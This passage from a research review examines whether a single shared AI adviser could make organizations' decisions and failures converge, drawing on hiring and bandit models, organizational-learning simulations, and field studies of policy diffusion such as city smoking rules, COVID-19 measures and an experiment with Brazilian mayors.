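Polyculture does well in these models because the firms together have more information than a single algorithm does. Hedden and Raghavan point out that a shared algorithm could use all that information. Such an algorithm would be an ensemble, a single system that combines the judgments of several models.

They tested this in simulations with 1,000 candidates, whose true values followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate of a candidate's value contained a random error with a standard deviation of 0.5. Under ordinary monoculture, all firms shared one estimate per candidate. Under polyculture, each firm had its own. Under ensemble monoculture, all firms shared the average of the estimates that the polyculture firms would have made. Firms hired the best candidates under ensemble monoculture, slightly worse ones under polyculture,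 and worse ones still under ordinary monoculture. This held whether firms hired in turn or all at once, and for every number of firms tested.

Averaging works because independent errors partly cancel out. With 25 firms, the standard deviation of the averaged error falls from 0.5 to 0.5/√25, or 0.1. Under polyculture each firm still decides with an error of 0.5, although the market as a whole corrects some of the mistakes. Hedden and Raghavan doubt that such ensembles are always practical, because someone must first carry out all the separate evaluations. Building a hiring algorithm would have little point if every hiring manager still had to give an opinion.

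For practices, an ensemble would make a bad recommendation less likely, but all 100 hospitals would still get the same one.

### When bad luck ends the search

The objection that Hedden and Raghavan find most compelling is that monoculture may lead to too little exploration of uncertain options. They study this with a multi-armed bandit problem, in which people repeatedly choose between options with unknown success rates.

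The main version of the model has two options, and everyone starts with the same few results from each. People then arrive one at a time, choose an option and see whether it succeeds, but never learn how the other would have done. They are all greedy, meaning they choose whichever option has the better average so far. Under monoculture, each person sees every earlier choice and result, while under polyculture, people belong to separate groups and see only their own group's results. At the end, an observer pools all the data and picks the option with the better average. The theorem, stated informally, is that after enough choices the observer is more likely to miss the better option under monoculture.

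Suppose, for example, that hospitals are choosing between two triage rules. They know the old rule works for 50% of patients, but they don't know that the new one works for 70%. In a small pilot, the new rule succeeded three times and failed once, so its successes lead its failures by two. The hospitals share all their results and use the new rule for as long as its successes outnumber its failures. The lead usually grows, but an unlucky run of early failures can erase it. The chance that this ever happens is (0.3/0.7)², or about 18%. If it does, every hospital goes back to the old rule and nobody collects more results on the new one, so the hospitals never learn that it is better.

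Now suppose the hospitals form four groups that start from the same pilot but then see only their own results. Each group still has an 18% chance of dropping the new rule. The chance that all four drop it is 0.18 to the fourth power, or about 0.1%. If even one group keeps the rule, its results eventually show that the rule works for 70% of patients.

In this example, the expected share of hospitals that drop the better rule is 18%, whether or not they are separated. But separating them makes it very unlikely that all of them drop it, and produces the evidence that would let hospitals that dropped it switch back. Those hospitals benefit only if someone compares the groups' results, as the observer does in the theorem.

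Unlike an information cascade, this failure can happen even when everyone sees all the results. An adviser with access to every hospital's outcomes could prevent a cascade and still abandon a good rule too soon, because it would have no new outcomes to learn from.

In *Bandit Social Learning*, Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2023) proved that greedy choosers with a shared history can fail in this way even when they start with many results for each option. In *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes*, Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins (2026) let each person make several choices in a row, which gave people a reason to experiment for their own benefit. The group as a whole still explored too little, and this was typical, not just a worst case.

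### One person, one job; one practice, any number of users

Firms that share a ranking still hire different people, because two firms cannot hire the same person. When the first takes the top candidate, the second has to take the next one and learns how that person performs. Hedden and Raghavan simulated this with 100 candidates and 200 rounds of hiring. Polyculture still produced better hires than ordinary monoculture, and its pooled results identified the best candidates more accurately. An ensemble made the best hires and identified the best candidates about as well as polyculture.

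A choice is exclusive if one person choosing an option prevents others from choosing it. Hiring, college places and patented drugs are exclusive or nearly so. Film awards are not, because every jury can honor the same actor, and most practices are not exclusive either. All 100 hospitals can adopt the rule that the adviser ranks first, so none of them has to try the second-ranked rule.

The distinction weakens one part of the defense of monoculture and strengthens one objection to it. The reply about exclusion does not apply to practices, because an adviser that underrates a good teaching method can keep it out of every school. The exploration theorem assumes that anyone can choose any option regardless of what others choose, which is usually true of practices. Hedden and Raghavan say that where this assumption holds, the theorem gives "a strong reason to favor polyculture". They leave medicine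 and other fields to future work.

They also give several reasons why the failure may be less common in practice:

- Online platforms such as Google and Netflix do not always show what they currently rate highest. They also try out lower-rated results to learn about them.
- Users differ. If the new triage rule clearly suits children's hospitals, those hospitals will keep using it and producing results.
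- Some people ignore advice or like to take risks, and a small share of them can explore enough for everyone.

In the triage example, the last of these would be very effective. Suppose all the hospitals have dropped the new rule except for a few that use it regardless. At that point the rule has had as many successes as failures, so there is a 70% chance that the next patient's result puts it ahead again. Even if that patient does badly, later results will eventually put it ahead.

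The first reason applies less easily to advice on practices. A streaming service can test an unpopular film on a few thousand viewers with almost no harm. To explore, an adviser would sometimes have to recommend a triage rule that currently looks worse, and few hospitals would accept such a rule to benefit later hospitals. Hedden and Raghavan raise the same problem about users in general, but note that large platforms experiment anyway.

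### Separate advisers can get stuck too

Exploration can also fail when firms don't share an adviser. *When Artificial Intelligence Does Strategy*, a 2026 article in the journal *Strategy Science*, models a market in which each firm lets a private AI agent choose its strategy. The agent has a large but finite catalog of business models. In each period it forecasts how each one would perform, picks the one that looks best, and updates its forecasts from the results. It gets no data on how the other options would have performed.

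The article proves that such a market eventually comes arbitrarily close to a self-confirming equilibrium, in which each agent's choice is best according to its own forecasts, and those forecasts are accurate for the options it actually chooses. Forecasts about untried options can stay wrong forever because no outcome contradicts them.

In one example, two firms make the same product and choose how much to produce. Each firm's agent starts out believing that a low output of 22.5 units is the most profitable. If both produce that much, each firm earns about 1,013, which confirms that low output pays well. A firm that raised its output to 30 while the other stayed at 22.5 would earn 1,125. Neither agent tries this because both underestimate the profit, and without trying it they never get a result that would correct the estimate. The mistake benefits the firms, which would each earn only 900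 if both produced 30, but their customers pay higher prices.

This is not a model of monoculture, because each agent learns only from its own firm's history. Separate advisers could get stuck on different options, which would preserve some variety. But the two agents in the example start with the same beliefs, so they get stuck on the same option without sharing any data. Firms that use separate copies of one AI model might also get stuck on the same option.

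In the model, a manager can restart the search by adding a new business model to the catalog, but has little reason to do so while profits are high. Similarly, a hospital whose triage rule has worked well for years has little reason to look for another, at least until a shock arrives.

### How much depends on independence

The case for polyculture in these models depends on decision-makers making mistakes independently. Hedden and Raghavan consider full independence implausible. Human recruiters share biases, such as overrating attractive candidates, and developers often train algorithms on overlapping data.

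Even a small correlation between evaluators' mistakes can remove the advantage of using more than one. In the example of the outstanding candidate, two human evaluators with independent mistakes did better than one shared algorithm, by 75% to 70%. If their mistakes have a correlation of 0.2, their figure also falls to 70%. Correlation also removes much of the benefit of ensembles. If the errors of 25 estimates have a correlation of 0.5, averaging them reduces the standard deviation of the error from 0.5 to only about 0.36, compared with 0.1 if the errors are independent. Adding more estimates could never bring it below 0.35.

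*Monoculture Robust Learning* shows how shared data can produce such correlations. Suppose one person in 1,000 belongs to a group of well-qualified people, and developers train several hiring models on the same sample of 1,000 people. The sample has a 37% chance of including nobody from the group. In that case, none of the models has any evidence about the group, and all of them may reject the same qualified applicant, even if each model is accurate overall. If four models each had their own sample, the chance that all four samples lacked the group would be about 2%.

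Separate samples would not help if developers collected them before the group existed. No hospital's earlier records include patients with the new virus, so four triage models trained on data from four different hospitals could all rank these patients too low.

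## Simulations of organizations learning from shared best practices

The value of a practice usually depends on what else an organization does, whereas in the models of hiring and of repeated choice, an option is better or worse for everyone. The pool of advice also changes as organizations follow it, because what they do becomes evidence for later advice. Researchers study both complications with simulations, in which a program creates a population of artificial firms, gives each one rules for experimenting and copying, and records what happens over many rounds. The results mainly concern whether practices converge, which is the third link in the chain, and whether a group that has converged can still find something better.

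### Learning too fast from a common source

An early and influential model, from *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (March, 1991), has 50 people in one organization and a code, meaning the organization's official beliefs. The truth consists of 30 facts, each +1 or −1. Each person starts with a random belief about each fact, which can be no opinion, and the code starts with no position on any fact. Nobody observes the truth directly. In each period, every belief that differs from the code's has a fixed chance of changing to match it, and the code moves toward the majority view among the people who are right about more facts than the code is.

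Eventually everyone agrees with the code, whether or not it is right. March ran the simulation 80 times and found that the final beliefs were most accurate when the code learned quickly from people but people learned slowly from the code. Adopting the code helps people at first, because it is more accurate than the average person. But the code can learn only from people who disagree with it, and fast learners stop disagreeing too soon. A mixture of fast and slow learners did better than a uniform group with the same average speed. Before beliefs settled, the slow learners contributed most of the improvement and the fast learners got most of the benefit, so nobody had a personal reason to learn slowly.

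Convergence did more damage when the truth could change. When each fact had a 2% chance of flipping each period, the code's accuracy rose at first, then fell to the level of chance. Replacing about 10% of the people with newcomers each period prevented this. The newcomers knew less on average than the people they replaced, but some were right where the code was wrong. If hospitals are like the people in this model and an AI adviser is like the code, an adviser that learns from hospitals' practices may benefit when some hospitals are slow to follow its advice.

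*The Parable of the Hare and the Tortoise*, by Lazer and Friedman, models agents working on a complex problem, with the less successful copying the more successful and no central code. The more efficiently their network spreads information, the better the group does early on and the worse it does in the long run. An efficient network spreads a good early solution to everyone before they have looked much further, while an inefficient one leaves time for a more thorough search. An AI adviser that told every hospital what the best hospital was doing would make the network about as efficient as it could be.

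That result depends on how much agents copy. *Copy or collaborate?* (2025) adds agents who can also work together to find solutions none of them would have found alone. Agents who mostly copy still do better in sparse networks, but those who mostly collaborate do better in highly connected ones. Results from experiments with people are also mixed. In *Facts and Figuring*, Shore, Bernstein and Lazer (2015) had people solve a complex problem in 16-person networks. Dense clusters led them to gather more varied information but propose less varied theories.

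### Why one practice can help one hospital and harm another

Suppose an emergency department makes three yes-or-no decisions: whether nurses order blood tests when patients arrive, whether the laboratory has staff overnight, and whether minor cases get a separate fast track. The table gives an invented performance score for each combination.

| | No fast track | Fast track |
|---|---|---|
| Neither door tests nor night lab | 50 | 60 |
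| Door tests only | 40 | 35 |
| Night lab only | 45 | 55 |
| Door tests and night lab | 70 | 65 |

Door tests pile up overnight if the laboratory has no night shift, and the night shift has little to do without door tests. Once a hospital has both, adding a fast track takes away nurses it needs at the door.

Hospital A has only a night lab, so it scores 45. Adding door tests raises its score by 25 points, to 70. Hospital B has only a fast track and scores 60. Adding door tests lowers its score by 25 points, to 35. The local fit of door tests is therefore good in A and poor in B.

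Hospital B is also stuck. Its score would drop to 50 without its fast track, to 35 with door tests and to 55 with a night lab, even though a score of 70 is possible. Researchers picture such scores as heights on a landscape, where each step changes one decision. Hospital B is on a low peak and would have to go down before it could climb the higher one. A landscape with many peaks is called rugged, and landscapes tend to become more rugged as more decisions depend on each other.

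B can get off its peak by borrowing practices from other hospitals. If it adopts door tests and a night lab together, it reaches 65, and it can then reach 70 by dropping the fast track.

### A hundred firms and a catalogue

Almirall and Tucci (2026), in *Improving Today, Narrowing Tomorrow*, simulated 100 firms on landscapes with 48 yes-or-no decisions. They mention generative AI as an illustration but did not test any AI system. Each decision contributes a random number between 0 and 1, which depends on that decision and on K others. A firm's score is the average of its 48 contributions:

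score = (c₁ + c₂ + … + c₄₈) / 48.

A random combination of decisions scores 0.5 on average. The simulations used five values of K, from 4 to 46. All the firms in a run face the same landscape, so a practice suits one firm better than another only because their other decisions differ.

In each of 400 rounds, a firm first looks for a single change that would raise its score. It can learn from others only if there is no such change. In one version, it looks at ten other firms and copies part of what the best one does.

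In another version, stuck firms choose from a catalogue of practices. To build it, the program takes the ten best distinct combinations of decisions in the population. For every group of two or more combinations, the decisions they all share form a practice, like "door tests and a night lab" in the example. The catalogue lists up to 100 practices without estimating their value. A stuck firm draws up to ten, works out how each would change its own score after some follow-up adjustments, and adopts the best one if it helps. The program rebuilds the catalogue every round, so the practices firms adopt now limit which ones it can list later. If the ten combinations are very similar, many groups share the same decisions and the catalogue contains few real alternatives.

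Over the second 200 rounds, copying the best peer cut the share of firms with distinct combinations of decisions from 0.980 to 0.839. Choosing from the catalogue by local fit cut it only from 0.975 to 0.915. Almirall and Tucci explain that copying pulls firms toward the same few leaders, while firms that check local fit can choose different practices from the same catalogue. The best score that any firm had found was about the same under both methods at round 200, but by round 400 it was higher among the catalogue users.

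This comparison changes several things at once, including where practices come from and whether firms check that those practices suit them, so it cannot show which change preserved variety. The measure is also crude, because two firms count as distinct even if they differ on only one of the 48 decisions.

A companion paper, *From Individual to Social Imitation* (Almirall and Tucci, 2026), separates the effect of having the catalogue from the effect of checking whether practices fit. Firms that took practices from the catalogue without checking their fit did no better than firms that copied part of a peer's strategy. Firms that checked did better when decisions were highly interdependent. For these firms, choosing from the catalogue or from parts of one peer's strategy made little difference in smaller problems, but the catalogue had an advantage in larger ones, where a single peer offered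 too few alternatives.

Firms whose estimates of a practice's value had a correlation of 0.5 with its true value got about half of the gain from checking that perfect judgment would have given them, while firms whose estimates were unrelated to the true value got almost none. The ability to judge practices helped only the firms that had it. In *Improving Today, Narrowing Tomorrow*, firms that could compare ten practices averaged about 0.684 and the others about 0.667, and the others did not improve as the share of capable firms rose from a quarter to three quarters.

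However, being able to compare practices helped little when the firms were alike. In the most diverse populations, comparing ten practices instead of seeing just one raised the best score found by 0.0091. In the most homogeneous ones, it added only 0.0004. Almirall and Tucci also found that building the catalogue from ten random firms instead of the ten best lowered the best score by 0.0021, while starting with nearly identical firms lowered it by 0.0268. In this model, selecting better sources could not make up for a lack of variety among the firms.

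Identifying which practices help also requires data on unsuccessful firms. In the companion paper, the ten leaders all performed so well that comparing them could not show which of their shared practices had helped. That required comparing firms with and without each practice across the whole population. An AI adviser that learned mostly from published success stories would face the same problem.

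### One recommendation for every firm

Another version of the simulation resembles an adviser that gives everyone the same answer. Firms must adopt the practice with the most support among the leaders, whether or not it fits. When this rule applied to every adoption from the catalogue, the best score found was 0.0099 lower than when firms chose freely. This loss is small, about 4% of the gap between the best score under free choice (0.740) and the average for a random combination (0.5).

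The rule made firms less alike. All of them ended up with distinct combinations of decisions, compared with 92.2% under free choice, and two firms differed on 22.6 decisions on average, up from 18.1. The required practice conflicted with different decisions in different firms, so each firm adjusted in its own way. Similarly, one hospital required to introduce door tests might hire night laboratory staff, while another might close its fast track. But firms can differ on many decisions and still share the required practice, and a weakness in that practice alone could make them fail together.

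Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin (2026), in *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science*, found the opposite effect on variety in a similar model with a simulated AI adviser. In the model, 100 research teams each make 20 decisions. For ten of these, the adviser always recommends the settings that the most successful team is using. A team adopts them only if they improve its own score. Teams can also experiment or copy successful neighbors. Variety during the search was 25% lower on average than in communities without an adviser.

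The models' different rules may explain the contrast. Teams in this model reject advice that does not fit, so they rarely have to make the adjustments that made firms diverge in the other model. They also copy their neighbors' entire strategies, so nearly every community ends up with a single strategy even without an adviser.

Despite the loss of variety, moderate use of the adviser improved the teams' final average score when the ten decisions it covered depended little on the other ten. When the two sets were more closely connected, the adviser made little difference at best and did harm if teams used it often. Part of the harm arose because a team that asked for advice could not experiment in the same round.

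Teams that could experiment with 15 of the 20 decisions themselves gained from the adviser at first but often ended up worse off than without it. Teams that could experiment with only five still had small gains at the end. Fazelpour and colleagues also simulated an adviser that took each team's other decisions into account, which helped under a wider range of conditions. But this adviser had perfect information about the team's situation and the effect of every change it considered.

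### Disruption in similar and diverse industries

Variety can help protect against a shock, but Almirall and Tucci found a complication. Halfway through some runs, the program redrew the contributions of some or all of the decisions and changed which decisions depended on which. Firms kept their existing practices, but the value of those practices had changed. The table compares the most homogeneous industry with the most diverse one when the program redrew everything.

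| | Most homogeneous | Most diverse |
|---|---|---|
| Share of distinct firms before the disruption | 40% | 98% |
| Best score found, no disruption | 0.7108 | 0.7402 |
| Best score found, complete disruption | 0.7160 | 0.7317 |

The disruption raised the best score found in the homogeneous industry and lowered it in the diverse one. Even after the disruption, the diverse industry scored higher (0.7317 versus 0.7160). The disruption's effect on the best score changed from positive to negative when about 68% of firms were distinct, although that threshold applies only to this model.

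This pattern arises because a disruption makes old knowledge less useful but can also create new ways to improve. In the emergency department example, suppose a new bedside test works without a laboratory. Door tests combined with a fast track now score 75 instead of 35, and the other scores stay the same. Hospital B was stuck at 60 but can now reach 75 by adding door tests. The previous best advice for B, to combine door tests with a night lab, would take it only to 70.

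In the simulation, a complete disruption moved nearly every firm off its peak. Firms in the homogeneous industry had quickly run out of improvements, and the disruption nearly doubled the average number of improving changes they made, from 12.7 to 23.8. Firms in the diverse industry were still finding improvements without a disruption, so their average rose only from 37.1 to 40.3.

Before the disruption, choosing from the catalogue by local fit gave firms an average score 0.0210 higher than making random changes of the same size at the same rate. Immediately afterward, this advantage almost disappeared, falling to 0.00007. It mostly recovered within about 20 rounds as firms built up new experience. The diverse industry had more to lose because its catalogue had offered more useful choices.

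New openings alone were not enough. When firms could make only single changes and had no catalogue, a complete disruption had no clear effect on the best score found in the homogeneous industry. Greater variety among firms also did not seem to explain the benefit of disruption by itself, because runs with larger increases in variety did not show larger gains.

### Practices that stay popular after they stop working

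A practice stays in the catalogue if at least two of the ten leading combinations include it. Right after a complete disruption, 93.4% of published practices still had that support. But the diversity of their local fit, or how much their effects on a given firm differed, fell to 58.1% of what it had been. Popularity was therefore a poor test of whether a practice was still useful. When the disruption redrew only a quarter of the decisions, 97.9% of practices kept their support and the diversity of their local fit fell to 89.5% of its former level.

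The gap arises because a disruption changes the value of practices before firms have had time to change which ones they use. Almirall and Tucci also tried keeping part of the old catalogue instead of rebuilding it. This raised firms' average score by 0.0013 when nothing had changed, but lowered it by 0.0038 after a complete disruption.

An AI adviser that judged triage rules by how many hospitals used them could make this mistake when a new virus arrived. The SOFA score appeared in most of the ventilator policies in the pandemic survey, but its wide use was little evidence of how well it worked for COVID-19 patients. An adviser that checked recent outcomes could detect the problem sooner, and regularly retesting the practices in a catalogue could also reveal it sooner.

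### The best score and the number of failures

The main outcome in these simulations, which Almirall and Tucci call discovery, is the best score any firm finds. This score can rise while most firms do worse, so a health ministry would probably care more about the average. In one test, firms could change at most 20 decisions in each half of the simulation. In homogeneous industries, a complete disruption raised the best score by 0.0025 but lowered the average firm's score by 0.0082.

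Less variety can also lower the best result and raise the worst. Suppose the results of 100 firms vary independently around an average of 0, with a standard deviation of 1. The best will be about 2.5 on average, and the worst about −2.5. If advice raises every firm's average to 0.5 but halves the spread, the expected best falls to about 1.75 and the expected worst rises to about −0.75. March also argued that the more rivals a firm has, the more its chance of coming first depends on variability. Advice that narrows the range of results could therefore reduce discovery but still prevent some failures, provided it does not also make failures happen together.

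A complete disruption also differs from the virus in the triage example. The virus harms hospitals because they share a particular rule, whereas a complete disruption replaces the value of every combination of decisions at once. By the scoring formula, a firm that had reached 0.68 would fall to 0.5 on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.04, however unusual its practices were. Nearly every firm in either industry would therefore drop at the same time, but their new scores could differ unless their decisions were identical.

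Partial disruptions are closer to the virus, because they leave some decisions unaffected. When the program redrew a quarter of the decisions, the best score found rose from 0.7108 to 0.7136 in the most homogeneous industry and fell from 0.7402 to 0.7340 in the most diverse one. Firms in this model never close, however low their scores fall. To test whether variety prevents firms from failing together, a simulation would also need to set a score below which a firm fails and count how many firms fall below it in the same round.

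## Field studies of practices spreading before AI advisers

Field studies look at what real organizations do, whereas simulations assume rules for how firms copy one another. Many of the field studies concern governments, whose laws leave dated public records. They provide evidence on whether organizations act on outside information and whether their practices converge, which are the second and third links of the chain. Most of them track who adopted what and when, which makes it hard to tell influence from coincidence.

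### Similar choices without copying

In 1889 the British scientist Francis Galton commented on a paper that compared marriage customs among many peoples. He objected that some of these peoples might have taken their customs from a common source, so they would not count as independent evidence. Gilardi (2012), in *Transnational diffusion*, traces the study of interdependence to this objection, now called Galton's problem.

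Many things besides copying can make governments act alike. North Carolina once passed a law that would stop its localities from making their own smoking rules, but gave them three months to act first. Localities passed 89 new rules in that window, compared with 16 in all the years before. They were responding to the same deadline, whether or not they also watched each other. In Massachusetts, state money for local tobacco control helped explain why towns adopted restrictions. The U.S. federal government got many states to lower speed limits and raise the drinking age by threatening to withhold highway funds.

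A shared funder can make cities look as if they are copying one another. Suppose two states have 100 cities each, and the cities all ignore one another. In the first state, a foundation pays cities to restrict smoking, and each city without a rule has a 20% chance of adopting one in any year. In the second state, nobody pays, and the chance is 2%. After three years, about 49 cities in the first state have a rule, compared with about 6 in the second. In the fourth year, the remaining cities in the first state are still ten times as likely to adopt one as those in the second. A researcher who didn't know about the foundation would find that cities adopt far more often where many others already have, and could easily conclude that they were copying.

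One remedy is to compare each state only with itself over time. In the first state, the yearly chance of adoption stays at 20% while the number of adopters climbs from 0 to 49, so the apparent influence disappears. But if the foundation raises its grants every year, the chance of adoption rises along with the number of adopters, and influence falsely appears again. More generally, Gilardi points out that this kind of correction accounts for lasting differences between places but not for differences in how they change.

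*A Formal Model of Learning and Policy Diffusion* (Volden, Ting and Carpenter, 2008) compares a model in which governments learn only from their own experiments with one in which they also learn from each other's. Governments behave so similarly in the two models that much of the accepted evidence of diffusion could have come from governments acting independently.

Occasionally a document shows that one adopter copied another. Gilardi retells a case in which Venezuela copied Mexico's tax blacklist so literally that the Venezuelan law referred to the wishes of the Mexican legislature. Mexico's list had included Venezuela, so Venezuela blacklisted itself. But usually researchers have only the dates of adoption and whatever they can measure about the adopters.

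### Smoking rules in 675 US cities

Shipan and Volden (2008), in *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion*, tested learning, competition, imitation (their word for emulation) and coercion side by side. They followed the 675 US cities with at least 50,000 people from 1975 to 2000 and recorded when each city first restricted smoking in government buildings, smoking in restaurants, or young people's access to cigarettes. For each rule and each year, they estimated the odds that a city without the rule would adopt it. On average, about 1.5% of the cities without a rule adopted it each year.

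Each mechanism has its own measure, shown in the table. The third column gives the estimate from a model with only that mechanism, and the fourth gives the estimate from a model with all of them.

| Mechanism | What changes | Change in yearly odds of adoption, alone | With the other mechanisms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning | Share of the state's population living under other cities' rules rises by 10 percentage points | +49% | +38% |
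| Competition | Population of cities within 10 miles that lack the rule, relative to the city's own, rises by one standard deviation | −33% | −26% |
| Imitation | The nearest bigger city has the rule | about three times as high | +58% |
| Coercion | The state has its own law | −26% | −29% |
| Coercion | The state forbids or limits local rules | −94% | −94% |

The estimate for imitation shrinks most, because much of what looks like following the nearest bigger city is part of a statewide pattern. A study that measured only that one neighbor's effect would have badly overstated it. Coercion is unusual here because states mostly used their power to stop cities from acting. Tobacco companies lobbied for such state laws to block strict local ones.

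Shipan and Volden also tested whether each mechanism's effect lasted as long as expected. A city that imitates a leader for prestige should do so quickly or not at all, whereas learning from results elsewhere and the fear of losing restaurant customers to competitors should influence cities for years. When they replaced each measure with its value two years earlier, the coefficient for imitation fell by nearly half, while those for learning and competition fell by less than a quarter.

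If the nearest bigger city had a rule, the odds of adoption were 59% higher for a city of 50,000 people but only 34% higher for a city of 500,000, and the effect disappeared at about 1.2 million. Larger cities responded more to what the rest of the state had done. Shipan and Volden attribute this to larger cities having bigger and more professional governments.

The main weakness is the measure of learning, which counts how many people live under a rule but doesn't measure whether the rule worked. Shipan and Volden call it an opportunity to learn, and defend it on the grounds that cities rarely repealed these rules and later research found them effective. But an information cascade, in which cities see each other's choices but not the results, would produce the same estimate. The controls, which include income, education, smoking rates, lobbying and the calendar year, don't rule out a common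 cause either. If an antismoking group worked from city to city within one state, the resulting rules would still show up as learning.

### COVID-19 measures in 36 countries

Governments had much less time to learn from each other in March 2020. Sebhatu, Wennberg and colleagues examined 36 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, in *Explaining the homogeneous diffusion of COVID-19 nonpharmaceutical interventions across heterogeneous countries* (2020). These countries differed in the age of their populations, their hospitals and how far the virus had spread, but about 80% of them adopted the same four measures within two weeks.

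Sebhatu and colleagues estimated the daily rate at which countries adopted each of five nationwide measures, such as closing schools or canceling public events, counting from the day each country reported its first case. The data run to March 30 and contain 138 adoptions. Each earlier adopter in the same region raised a country's rate by 32% (95% confidence interval 13% to 54%). A country with three earlier adopters in its region would act at about 2.3 times the rate of a similar country with none.

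More democratic countries acted more slowly but responded more strongly to their neighbors. Densely populated countries acted faster, and countries with more hospital beds acted more slowly. The number of deaths a country had reported was a poor predictor.

Sebhatu and colleagues call the shared threat of the virus "at best, a partial answer" to why these governments acted when they did, because apart from population density, a country's own needs were not the main predictors of how fast it acted. To help separate copying from a common response to the virus, they counted earlier adopters by region as well as across the OECD. The OECD count might reflect only a shared problem, but influence should be stronger between neighbors. The regional count had the larger effect.

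However, neighbors share outbreaks as well as ideas. If the virus spreads through one region first, the governments there will act first, and each will appear to follow the others. Controlling for deaths only partly solves this, since people die weeks after they catch the virus and governments may act before then. The number of earlier adopters can also only rise over time, and alarm about the virus was rising over the same days. Alarm alone could therefore make adoption look faster wherever more countries had already acted. Sebhatu and colleagues added a marker for the period after March 11, when the World Health Organization declared a pandemic, and their main results held. But a single date cannot capture a month of worsening news. The 32% estimate is probably best read as an upper range for neighbors' influence, with some unknown part of it due to the shared threat.

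Governments also shared a source of advice. On March 16, researchers at Imperial College London released a simulation of how such measures would affect deaths and demand for hospital care. Sebhatu and colleagues describe it as one of the studies that political decision-makers cited most widely. Governments that read it could have acted at the same time without watching one another, much as hospitals might after consulting the same AI adviser. But governments did not simply follow the study. Bans on public events were among the most common measures, although the simulation suggested they would do relatively little to reduce deaths. Some governments may have imposed these bans before the study came out.

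Sebhatu and colleagues analyzed when governments acted, not how well the measures worked. They suggest that countries following one another may have locked down too early or too late, but say they cannot judge what timing would have been best.

### An experiment with Brazilian mayors

Random assignment avoids Galton's problem. If researchers randomly give information to some governments and not others, shared problems, shocks and funders affect both groups alike. For *How Research Affects Policy* (2021), Hjort, Moreira and colleagues did this at a large convention for newly elected and reelected mayors in Brazil in late 2016.

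The sample was 1,818 mayors of municipalities with 5,000 to 100,000 people. The researchers invited 881 of them, chosen at random, to a 45-minute session on letters that remind people to pay their taxes. The presenter explained how such letters work, went through the results of several trials and handed out a short written summary. In one trial, in Peru, simple reminders raised compliance by 10%, and letters that also said most people pay on time raised it by 20%.

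The session drew 37.9% of the invited mayors. Interviewers who didn't know which mayors had been invited phoned the municipalities 15 to 24 months later and reached at least one official in 81% of them. In the control group, 31.7% of respondents reported using reminders. Attending the session raised that share by 10.3 percentage points.

Hjort and colleagues compared all the invited mayors with all those not invited, because the mayors who chose to come may already have been keener on tax collection than those who stayed away. They then scaled up the difference to account for the invited mayors who never came. Before this scaling, the invitation raised adoption by only about 4 points.

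The estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of 5.3 points and a 95% confidence interval from about zero to 21 points. The outcome is also based on officials' reports rather than on taxes paid. Two checks make biased reporting less likely. Reports from tax officials, who had not attended the session, gave almost the same result as the mayors' reports, and the session had no effect on the use of online procurement, an unrelated practice.

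This experiment showed that advice from one central source can change what many governments do, which the observational studies could not establish. About 334 mayors attended the session, which raised adoption by 10.3 percentage points, so roughly 34 municipalities took up the practice because of it. This was probably good for them, since the letters are cheap and several trials supported them. But Hjort and colleagues cannot rule out that a recommendation with no evidence behind it would have worked just as well. If so, a confident presenter with a useless practice might have persuaded a similar number of mayors, though nobody tested this.

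In a separate experiment on how officials weigh evidence, the same team asked 764 municipal officials to predict how much an early childhood program would improve children's test scores in their own municipality, then showed most of them the result of a real trial. On average, the officials moved their predictions toward the result, though about a quarter did not change theirs at all. They gave larger trials more weight, but the difference was smaller than statistics would justify. A trial in Colombia had about 11 times as many participants as one in Jamaica, so under simple assumptions it deserved about 11 times as much weight relative to the officials' prior beliefs. They gave it 1.8 times as much. They also gave trials from the United States as much weight as trials from Colombia and Jamaica. Hjort and colleagues take no position on whether that was a mistake. If a program's effects depend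 on local conditions, though, officials who ignore where the evidence comes from risk adopting practices that don't suit their municipality.

### Following the same advice without growing alike

Gilardi distinguishes diffusion, which is a process, from convergence, which is an outcome. The Brazilian result illustrates how a practice can spread without making organizations more alike. If the mayors who attended would otherwise have used reminders as often as the control group did, then without the session two municipalities picked at random would both use reminders or both not about 57% of the time (0.317² + 0.683²). With the session, adoption rises to 42%, and the two would match only about 51% of the time. Following the same advice made the group slightly more varied because most municipalities had previously been alike in not sending reminders. Adoption would have to pass 68% before the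 group was more alike than it had been at the start.

Municipalities that began sending letters may still have sent similar ones. The session recommended stating the deadline, mentioning fines and audits, and adding that most people pay on time, and it increased the use of letters with each of these features. If one of those features had backfired in a recession, for example, it could have done so in all of these municipalities at once.

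### From many sources of advice to one

An AI adviser would often give managers examples from places they know little about. Experiments suggest that distance is not much of an obstacle. *Why are Politicians More Likely to Learn From Neighbors?*, a working paper by Cruz and Pereira (2025), reports two field experiments that told local politicians in Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States about new policies and varied where the early adopters were. The experiments found no reliable evidence that geographic proximity mattered. *Studying policy diffusion at the individual level* reports experiments in which local officials were no more likely to seek out information about policies from their own country than from abroad. Governments may follow their neighbors mainly because they hear more about them, and an adviser with examples from everywhere would remove that advantage.

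How an adviser presents a practice could matter more. *Ideology, Learning, and Policy Diffusion* reports two survey experiments in which US municipal officials read about other cities' policies on zoning and home foreclosure. Officials were less willing to learn about a policy if their ideology inclined them against it, but stressing that the policy had succeeded or that members of their own party had adopted it elsewhere could overcome this reluctance. An adviser that tailored its arguments this way might persuade cities to adopt the same practice when they would otherwise have disagreed about it.

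The Brazilian mayors' trust in the research findings may not extend as easily to advice from AI models. The mayors heard the findings at a convention run by their own national association, in a session it organized with researchers from well-known universities. Hjort and colleagues caution that mayors might respond differently to other sources. Studies of the models' actual users would need to test whether managers follow AI advice to the same extent.

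The biggest difference between copying a nearby city and asking a shared AI adviser is the number of sources. In Shipan and Volden's data, the nearest bigger city to Oakland is San Francisco, and the nearest to Toledo, Ohio, is Cleveland. If Cleveland adopts a bad rule, Toledo may copy it, but Oakland has no particular reason to. Imitation makes cities within a region alike but leaves differences between regions. If Oakland and Toledo ask the same AI adviser, a mistake in its advice can reach both. Small cities, which imitated most in these data, may gain the most from better advice, but they also have the fewest staff to check it.

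None of the three main studies measured whether governments that shared a practice failed together. A version of the Brazilian experiment could do so by offering an AI adviser to a random half of a large group of hospitals, then recording each hospital's failures every month through several outbreaks or staff shortages. Comparing average failure rates would show whether the advice helped. To learn whether it made failures more correlated, researchers would have to compare how much the total number of failures in each half varies from month to month. That would take many months of data, because researchers can learn little from one bad outbreak about how often such outbreaks occur.

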